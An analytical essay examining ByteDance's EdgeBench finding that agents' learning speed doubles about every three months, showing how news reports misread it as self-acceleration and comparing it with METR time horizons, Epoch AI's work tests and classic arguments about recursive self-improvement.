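Claude Opus 4.8's six scores all fall within 0.2 points of a curve with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a *b* of exactly 1, on which learning never accelerates. A curve with a *b* of 1.1 and a ceiling of 54 fits nearly as well, but on it learning accelerates for only about the first three minutes. For GPT-5.5, *b* appears to be about 0.6, which means learning slows from the first minute. Six scores give only a rough estimate for each model, but any early acceleration in these averages must have been brief.

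In ByteDance's theory, a *b* near or below 1 means that the help an agent gets from its earlier successes grows no faster than the searching it needs for the next ones. The feedback may be real, but on average it is too weak to make an agent learn faster with each hour.

Single tasks can show a different pattern. On a task of packing irregular shapes into bins, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.6, 6.7, 6.9 and 9.6 points in successive two-hour periods, then 3.2 in the last one. An early improvement may have made the later ones easier, or the agent may have found a better method by chance in the ninth hour. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

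### What experience and memory added

ByteDance tested the value of experience directly by comparing continuous runs with repeated restarts. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in continuous 12-hour runs and 36.1 with six two-hour restarts. At each point in time, the researchers compared the continuous run's best score with the best score expected from the restarts that fit into the same time, such as three restarts after six hours.

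The gap widened to 6.9 points over the run. After two hours, both conditions consist of a single fresh attempt, so any difference between them is chance. But the start and end points don't show whether the gap grew steadily or opened early and then stayed the same. Even a steadily widening gap would not mean that the agent was learning faster and faster. Restarts bring diminishing returns, because a sixth attempt seldom beats the best of the first five by much, so a continuous run can pull ahead even while its own progress slows.

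The comparison also mixes two kinds of experience. A continuous run keeps both what the agent has found out and its half-finished program, so the agent doesn't have to start the program again. To help separate the two, *EdgeBench* includes a supplementary experiment on 14 tasks with a method called the Ralph loop. This method restarts the agent with an empty context window at least every two hours but keeps its files, including a progress report that the agent updates and to which the harness adds the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in the standard setup, which uses one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1 respectively, although some of its results rest on one or two runs.

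Losing the conversation did no harm on average, as long as the files survived. For these models, much of the benefit of a continuous run probably comes from the work and notes saved on disk. This supports the idea that stored experience is useful more than the idea that an agent gets better at learning as a run goes on, since a half-finished program can raise the final score without improving how the agent learns.

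The researchers also tested how much a larger context window helps. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with two window sizes, 1 million tokens and 200,000 tokens. The model could keep files in both cases. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12.

The version with the larger window was already ahead after two hours. It was still ahead after twelve, but its lead had shrunk by 1.4 points. If remembering more made learning compound, the lead should have grown. The ceiling on scores could explain part of the decline, since the version that was ahead had less left to gain.

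### The doubling across models

For the doubling result, ByteDance used shorter runs and tested more models than the five in its long runs. It chose leading models released between September 2025 and May 2026. Each model had three two-hour runs on each of 18 tasks, and the researchers measured its learning speed as the average number of points it gained in two hours.

The researchers chose these 18 tasks because the models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging 6.87. Otherwise, a model that already knew a lot about a subject could look like a fast learner. Similar first scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. Two programmers may both fail at first because neither knows the required file format, but once they fix that, the one who knows the subject better will improve faster. First scores this close to zero could easily hide such differences until later in the run. "Learning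 speed" in this study therefore includes how well a model uses what it already knows.

The researchers plotted each model's learning speed against its release date and fitted a line to the two fastest learners at each date. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, which was about three months. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released 221 days earlier. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days, somewhat faster than the fitted trend. A short series of models isn't enough to estimate the doubling time precisely.

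Newer models generally turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, and only newer GPT models also made more submissions. *EdgeBench* takes the larger share as evidence that newer models learn more from each interaction. But we would also expect it if they were better at programming and science, so that their ideas worked more often with or without feedback.

The doubling is compatible with the slowdown within each run, as the three invented models below illustrate. All three follow the log-sigmoid curve with a ceiling of 50 and a *b* of 1, so none accelerates. They differ only in how soon they reach half the ceiling.

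| Model | Time to half the ceiling | Gain in the first two hours | Gain in the last two of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 8 hours | 10 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 3 hours | 20 | 1.5 |
| Newest | 30 minutes | 40 | 0.4 |

Learning speed, as ByteDance measures it, doubles with each release. But every model learns more slowly the longer it works, and the newest model learns the slowest in the last two hours because it has almost nothing left to gain.

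The three-month doubling comes from comparing different models. Each model started every task afresh, stopped after two hours and passed nothing on to the next model. The experiment did not measure the contributions of extra compute, better data or help from earlier AI systems.

### How the result became a story about self-acceleration

If agents themselves doubled their learning speed every three months, as Chen wrote, an agent working for three months would learn twice as fast at the end as at the beginning. The longest run in the study lasted 72 hours, far too short to test this.

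The study found that an agent's score rises while it interacts with an environment and, separately, that newer models gain more points in two hours than older ones. Chen's sentence merges these findings and omits the comparison between models, so the interaction appears to cause the doubling. Chen also presents the study's "scaling law" as good news for an industry running short of training data, but that law is the log-sigmoid curve, which describes how progress levels off within a run.

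The wording then spread. A day later, Darth Sahara made the causal claim more explicit in a subheading, naming Chen's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, as the source. In Taiwan, TechNews reported in *資料枯竭危機有解？* (2026) that learning speed doubles about every three months after long interaction with real environments, and asked in the headline whether this might solve the data shortage.

ByteDance's presentation made the misreading easier. The project page for *EdgeBench*, dated 2 July, has the heading "AI learns from environments roughly twice as fast every three months". Here "AI" could mean a single system that keeps getting faster or the state of the technology as a whole. It means the second, because according to the text below the heading, the researchers tested successive model releases for two hours each. The page also describes the 12-hour tasks as "long enough for experience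 to compound", which suggests accelerating growth, although the average gains shrink throughout the run.

The company's blog post about *EdgeBench*, published on 7 July after these news reports, is clearer. It presents the experiment as a test of whether learning speed changes across model generations, and reports that "as model generations evolve, the speed of environment learning increases significantly".

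## What would a sound doubling-time estimate need?

ByteDance's three-month figure comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the learning speeds of a few leading models. For such a slope to support predictions, the scale must be one on which "twice as much" is meaningful, and every model must be tested on the same tasks. The estimate also needs enough models and dates to measure the slope precisely, and it should include the range of doubling times that the data allow. Other curves should fit clearly worse, and the trend should correctly predict the results of models released later. ByteDance gave every model the same 18 tasks, but the other requirements are harder to meet.

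### Two doubling times from one study

A doubling time calculated from two measurements is the time between them divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(later value / earlier value)

Learning speed rose eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days. The fitted trend has a doubling time of 91 days, or three months, which gives 2.4 doublings over the same period and only a 5.4-fold rise.

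The figures differ because the eightfold rise depends on only two models, while the line is fitted to all the leaders. GPT-5-Codex may have learned a little more slowly than the line predicts, or GPT-5.5 a little faster. Over a year, a 74-day doubling time multiplies learning speed by 31, compared with 16 for a 91-day doubling time.

A small error in the older model's gain can change the ratio a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5-Codex gained 5 points and GPT-5.5 gained 40. If GPT-5-Codex's true gain were 4, the ratio would be 10 and the doubling time 67 days. If it were 6, the doubling time would be 81 days. A one-point error in GPT-5.5's gain would barely change the doubling time.

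### What "twice as much" means on a 100-point scale

Twice as many benchmark points may not have a clear meaning, unlike twice as many hours or dollars. Suppose one grader awards points in proportion to the fuel a delivery plan saves, and another in proportion to the square root of that saving. Both rank every plan in the same order. If agents' savings double every three months, their points double every three months under the first grader and every six months under the second. A doubling time in points therefore depends partly on the grading rule, and *EdgeBench* averages over tasks with many different rules.

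The maximum score also limits how many times gains can double. First attempts on ByteDance's 18 tasks averaged 6.87 out of 100, so the average gain can't exceed about 93 points. A model that gains 40 points has room for only 1.2 more doublings, which would take less than four months at the reported rate. Even a series that began with a one-point gain could double only six and a half times, over about 20 months. Doublings also become harder near the maximum. Going from a gain of 10 to 20 closes 12% of the remaining distance to the maximum, while going from 40 to 80 closes about 75%, yet each counts as one doubling.

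One alternative is to measure how long an agent takes to reach a fixed score. The table applies this to the three invented models from the previous section, whose curves all have a ceiling of 50. Suppose their developers released them three months apart.

| Model | Gain in the first two hours | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Middle | 20 | 2 hours |
| Newest | 40 | 20 minutes |

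Learning speed doubles every three months when measured by points gained in two hours. For the same models and learning curves, it doubles every month and a half, rising 16-fold in six months, when measured by the time needed to gain 20 points. A claim that "learning speed doubles every three months" is therefore incomplete unless it states how speed was measured.

The time taken to reach a fixed score has no ceiling, and a halving is easy to interpret. But a model that never reaches the score has no measured time, and leaving such models out would make older generations look better than they were. The result can also depend on the chosen score, so researchers should report results for several scores.

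Clock time is a further problem because it partly reflects the speed of the computers that run the model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that customers can run Claude Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast if they pay double the price. An agent on the faster service could fit more attempts into two hours without being any better at learning from each one. The cost of reaching a fixed score avoids this problem, but it changes whenever a company changes its prices. Fable 5.2, for example, is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Plotting scores against time, cost and the amount of text generated would show whether the trend depends on any one of them.

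### How ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly zero to full marks

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize.

These scores show very rapid progress, but they don't yield a useful doubling time. If the score in March was 1%, the rise to 70.3% contains 6.1 doublings in eight months, or one every 40 days. If it was 0.1%, there were 9.5 doublings, or one every 26 days. The model failed almost everything at either starting score, but the choice between them changes the doubling time by a third. At the other end of the scale, a model at 70.3% has room for only half a doubling, and a model at 100% has none, so the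 test can't measure any improvement over GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted setup.

The setup changed the same model's score by about 30 points, and it also affects rankings. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79%, but on the adapted setup Astra scored above 79%. A trend line that used the standard setup for older models and adapted setups for newer ones would count improvements in the software around the model as improvements in the model.

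### Few models and a missing margin of error

ByteDance's models came out between September 2025 and May 2026, long enough for fewer than three doublings at the reported rate. They also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, because successive models from one company share data, methods and staff. If one is unusually good at these tasks, the next probably will be too.

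*EdgeBench* draws a 95% confidence band around the trend line but gives the doubling time only as about three months. The band shows the uncertainty in the line's height at each date, but a forecast also needs the uncertainty in the line's slope. If the slope could be 25% steeper or shallower, the doubling time could be anywhere from 73 to 121 days, and a year's growth anywhere from 32-fold to 8-fold.

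Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a doubling time with a method called the bootstrap. They draw 18 tasks at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and do the same with the runs and the models. Then they refit the line and record the doubling time. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values is the 95% interval.

A single task could change the estimate a great deal. An older model with an average gain of 5 points over 18 tasks has a total gain of only 90 points, and one task could supply all of them. If that task dropped out of the sample, the model would appear to learn nothing, and the estimated doubling time would shrink towards zero.

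### Rival curves and a test on later models

*EdgeBench* compares several S-shaped curves for progress within a run, but for the trend across models it fits only a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes exponential growth. An S-curve that levels off at the maximum gain of 93 might fit that trend about as well.

An exponential and a logistic S-curve can both be drawn through the illustrative gains of 5 and 40 points, 221 days apart. Halfway between the two dates, the exponential gives 14 points and the S-curve 16, a difference nobody could reliably detect with only a few models. But three months after the second date, the exponential gives 94 points, which is more than the maximum, while the S-curve gives 64.

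The trend could also reflect a one-time jump. ByteDance began its series in September 2025 because leading systems had just become capable of sustained autonomous runs, and the earliest models may have barely passed that threshold. If they often got stuck or gave up, fixing those faults would cause a steep rise that later models could not repeat. Fitting a separate line to the second half of the period would help show whether this happened, although it would use even fewer models.

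The best test is to fix the trend line, record its predictions, and then run later models on the same tasks. ByteDance did this within runs but not across models. On the original scale, the trend would soon fail this test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a 91-day doubling time predicts another 5.4-fold rise by the end of November. That stays within the scale's maximum only if GPT-5.5 gained 17 points or fewer. If it gained more, the doubling in points must have ended by now, even if agents kept improving as fast as before.

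### How the choice of tasks and models can tilt the trend

ByteDance chose tasks with similar first scores, which removes one bias that would hide progress, because a model that starts at 80 has little room to gain. But this selection can also exaggerate progress, because it favours tasks where a strong model made a poor first attempt by bad luck. The model then recovers quickly and appears to learn fast. Researchers can check for this by choosing tasks using one set of runs and measuring gains in a fresh set.

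The result could also be checked against the full set of 134 tasks, on which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, released 84 days apart, scored 29.7 and 39.0 after two hours. At the reported rate, the average gain over the first attempt should have risen 1.9-fold between the two releases. It would have risen by that much if both models' first attempts had averaged 19 points, but only 1.3-fold if they had averaged zero. The comparison would therefore need the first scores as well as the later ones.

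Fitting the line only to the two fastest learners at each date makes sense for measuring how fast the best agents are improving. But the top scores in any noisy test are partly due to luck, and luck tends to raise them more when researchers test more models. If ten models are equally good and their scores have a typical random error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average, compared with about 1 point for two models. The trend will therefore look too steep if researchers tested more models from later months, and too shallow if they tested more from earlier ones. Retesting the leaders and using only the new scores removes this effect. Separate lines for each developer, and one for all models, would show whether the trend depends on who leads.

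The leading model can also change with the mix of tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Jaeho Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reverses on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A task set with more programming would put a different model on the frontier.

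All of ByteDance's tasks provide rich feedback, usually from an automatic judge. This probably makes the trend steeper than it would be for general work, because developers can use the same kind of feedback in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It did not find the same speedup on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data there to rule one out. ByteDance could check how much feedback matters by comparing doubling times on tasks scored automatically and tasks graded by people. It could also withhold or delay the judge's feedback and see whether newer models keep their lead.

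Code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. If that share stays constant, agents do less useful work than the benchmark suggests, but the doubling time is unchanged. If newer models get better at passing tests without writing better code, the doubling time estimated from the benchmark will be too short.

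Developers may also train models on tasks that resemble the benchmark. They can do this without seeing the actual questions, and they may have good commercial reasons to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier test had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, most of them involving cybersecurity or machine learning. OpenAI had openly targeted these skills. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's result. The models do improve at such tasks, but the improvement may not extend to others.

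ByteDance has published 51 of its tasks, so the risk will grow for models released after July 2026. Evaluators can compare scores on the public and private tasks. A more demanding check is to test a model on tasks written after its release, in fields that developers have had little reason to target.

The harness is the last of these choices. Only the GPT models ran in Codex, so a comparison between companies also compares harnesses. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5 both used Codex, but a developer trains its newest model to work well with current tools, and an older model may work poorly with them. That would make the trend too steep. A harness tailored to the older models' weaknesses would instead make the trend too shallow.

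Memory settings also matter. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.8 points from a larger context window, which is a large difference when the older models' gains are small. Running every model in every harness with the same settings would show how much of the rise comes from the models. METR has made similar comparisons by running its own benchmark with Claude Code and Codex.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses a measure with more natural units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR first has people do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

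log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The number *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how much each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

The calculation of a time horizon doesn't include the time the AI takes. A model with a ten-hour horizon might spend 20 minutes on a task that takes a person ten hours. A time horizon therefore measures how capable a model is rather than how fast it learns, and its doubling time doesn't directly measure how fast agents learn during a job.

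In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, and the leading model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the old rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours in those 20 months, so progress clearly sped up. Here too, the endpoints give a different doubling time from the trend, since going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

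METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is for the length of tasks that models can complete, while ByteDance's three months is for the points they gain in two hours. The invented models above show how easily one set of learning curves can produce two different doubling times. The two estimates would confirm each other more strongly if a known relation connected the quantities they measure.

The horizon trend has held up under tests that no one has yet run on ByteDance's figure. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error multiplies every horizon by the same number, which leaves the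 ratios between them unchanged. If horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours should be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, they still double at each step.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, though the available data can't test this. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than reported.

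Nguyen and Fithian argue that successive doublings of the horizon also need not be equal gains in ability. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve for the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to a straight line, but they see no reason why it should stay straight for longer tasks.

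### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

The tasks have become too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them has a long horizon, but the test can't measure how long.

When a model's horizon is uncertain, so is the doubling time calculated from it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The central estimates imply a doubling in two months. But a true horizon of 5.3 hours would mean there was hardly any progress, and one of 66 hours would mean the doubling took less than three weeks.

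Longer tasks would help, but building them and timing people on them is expensive. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so a task that takes a person 30 hours can require more than 100 hours of skilled work. METR had too few valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian think the method will be difficult to extend beyond the 30 hours or so that the current tasks cover. Evaluators who add longer tasks should also run some older models on them, or they won't know whether a jump in the trend comes from the models or from the new tasks.

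Cotra's forecast is a useful test of a trend on later models. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of being below about 40. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to her original estimate, but it comes from a new set of tasks.

METR's update also includes work that a computer can't easily check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but these tasks have no agreed threshold for success, so researchers can't find the 50%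 success rate they need to calculate a horizon.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure useful work more directly by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and people grade the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

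Hong (November 2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. This matters for learning speed because an agent that settles for its first attempt can't learn much from feedback.

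The two rounds show how much a short-term trend depends on the choice of model. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's average rose by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Neither result can be turned into a doubling time, because a score of 65% can't double. A more useful measure might be the number of tasks a model can do to the employee standard, or the time a human needs to correct its work. Correction time could keep halving long after the percentage scores had stopped changing.

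In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is also widening. He compares horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on how index scores are converted to horizons, so they are less certain than they look. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the doubling time is longer for real work than for benchmarks, whereas a constant ratio between the horizons would make the two doubling times equal.

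## How strong must the feedback be for improvement to accelerate?

Improvement accelerates only if each gain in ability speeds up later research by more than the growing difficulty of that research slows it down. A doubling time measured up to now doesn't show which effect will be larger. People have argued about this question since the 1960s.

### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good started the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected such machines to design all later machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

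The conclusion needs another premise, because a machine that is twice as good at design may face a problem three times as hard. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this premise the proportionality thesis, which is that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

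In Good's account, one machine designs a better successor. An agent that learns its way around a company's files doesn't fit this account, because it gets better at its job without designing a successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as feedback in technological development. That feedback can involve people, agents, automated tests and computers together, so it doesn't require a program that rewrites itself.

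In a 2008 post quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky placed the loop inside a single system. Recursion begins, in his account, when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". The AI must then improve how it solves problems, including the problem of improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes this requirement as getting "better at getting better". An agent with fixed weights can improve its notes, tools and harness, but the same model still produces every step.

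According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop either to stall or to run away, and thought steady progress at a human pace extremely unlikely.

In his later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the question as one about returns on investment. He asks how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrates this with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

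How fast a loop improves depends on the length of each cycle as well as the strength of the feedback. An agent can rewrite a script in minutes, while a new model takes months to train and a chip factory takes years to build. So two loops with equal returns per cycle could improve at very different speeds.

Yudkowsky also describes how a loop could fizzle. If improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 6.908, and adding that improvement to the original work raises the yield only to 6.915. He argues for stronger returns partly from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also concerns the returns to natural selection, which may be weak evidence about the returns to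 software research.

### Hanson's objection and Bostrom's ratio

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one system or small team could pull away from everyone else. Hanson, an economist, doubts it. He points out that people have always used tools to improve other tools, sometimes in cycles. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

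Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that this happened because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project had too little "recursivity", his word for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

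Hanson did expect a great speedup, but from improvements in a whole economy's stock of tools. In 2008 he suggested that intelligent machines could cut the time world output takes to double from about 15 years to between a week and a month. An agent that writes itself a faster testing tool is doing the same thing on a much smaller scale, and Engelbart's experience is a reason to expect its gains to run out.

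Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the disagreement into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An agent learning on the job spends most of its effort on the task, so little of that effort counts as optimisation power. A loop begins when the system contributes more of the effort that improves it as it becomes more intelligent. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises in response.

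### The growth equation

Suppose optimisation power grows in proportion to a system's ability *A*, while recalcitrance grows more slowly, as *A*^0.2. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *A*/*A*^0.2, or *A*^0.8. This is one case of a more general equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

The constant *k* sets the pace. The exponent *p* measures how strong the feedback is after subtracting the growing difficulty of further progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* how the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones re-examined Good's claim using a model of this kind, with one number for the returns.

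Growth from 2*A* to 4*A* is twice as large an increase as growth from *A* to 2*A*, and it happens at 2^*p* times the speed. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^*p*, or 2^(1−*p*), times as long as the first. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *p* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 128 years | 256 years |
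| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10.4 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.9 months | 1.4 years |

With *p* = 0 there is no net feedback, so ability rises by the same amount every month. With *p* = 0.8 there is a loop, because a more able system improves faster in absolute terms. But each doubling takes longer than the last, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Even a fading loop can have a large effect. This one multiplies ability about 1,000-fold in five years, instead of 256-fold.

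With *p* = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 23 months. No real system can become infinitely capable, so something must weaken the feedback before then. The model can show that growth would accelerate, but not where the acceleration would end.

The contrast Yudkowsky draws between stalling and running away looks less stark near the threshold of *p* = 1. If *p* is 0.95, the tenth doubling takes 4.1 months instead of three, which could pass for steady growth. If *p* is 1.05, the infinite series of doublings takes more than seven years to complete. The ByteDance trend covers roughly three doublings, which would take 10.4 months at *p* = 0.8, 9 months at *p* = 1 and 7.9 months at *p* = 1.2. Noise in a few test scores could easily hide those differences.

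### Three meanings of one term

METR finds three uses of "recursive self-improvement". Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI progress. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Clark has also used the term more loosely. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing the fully autonomous "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get a compounding boost to their productivity.

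The growth equation helps distinguish feedback, faster-than-exponential growth and full autonomy. There is feedback if AI contributes anything to *p*, and growth is faster than exponential if *p* is above 1. Full autonomy means that AI does all the work, which doesn't determine *p*. A laboratory with no human researchers could have a *p* of 0.8 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, and a laboratory where people work with AI could have a *p* of 1.2.

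Two commentators can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, so Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration when outside inputs are held fixed.

### Splitting the feedback into parts

Their models begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same level of ability. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

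Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can then help find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second route the core feedback loop. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The exponent is

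*p* = direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1%, and that gain in capability raises the pace of research by 0.5%. Then *p* is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5, or 0.8. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that the same gain in capability raised the pace of research by 0.9%, *p* would be 1.2. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

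Because the links multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others, which would cause a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it only to $50.5 million. Progress may look explosive at first, but it stalls until AI can improve the other stage too.

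The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from those that matter elsewhere. AI systems could become far better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but AI's usefulness to the wider economy would not.

### A loose calibration

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for acceleration into three factors:

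return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs used to produce it. One estimate is that both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, used here to measure capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

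They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers put the productivity gain from using Claude at about fourfold. If the gain was negligible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the whole fourfold increase came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

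Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Research also needs compute, so speeding up people's work doesn't speed up research by the same factor.

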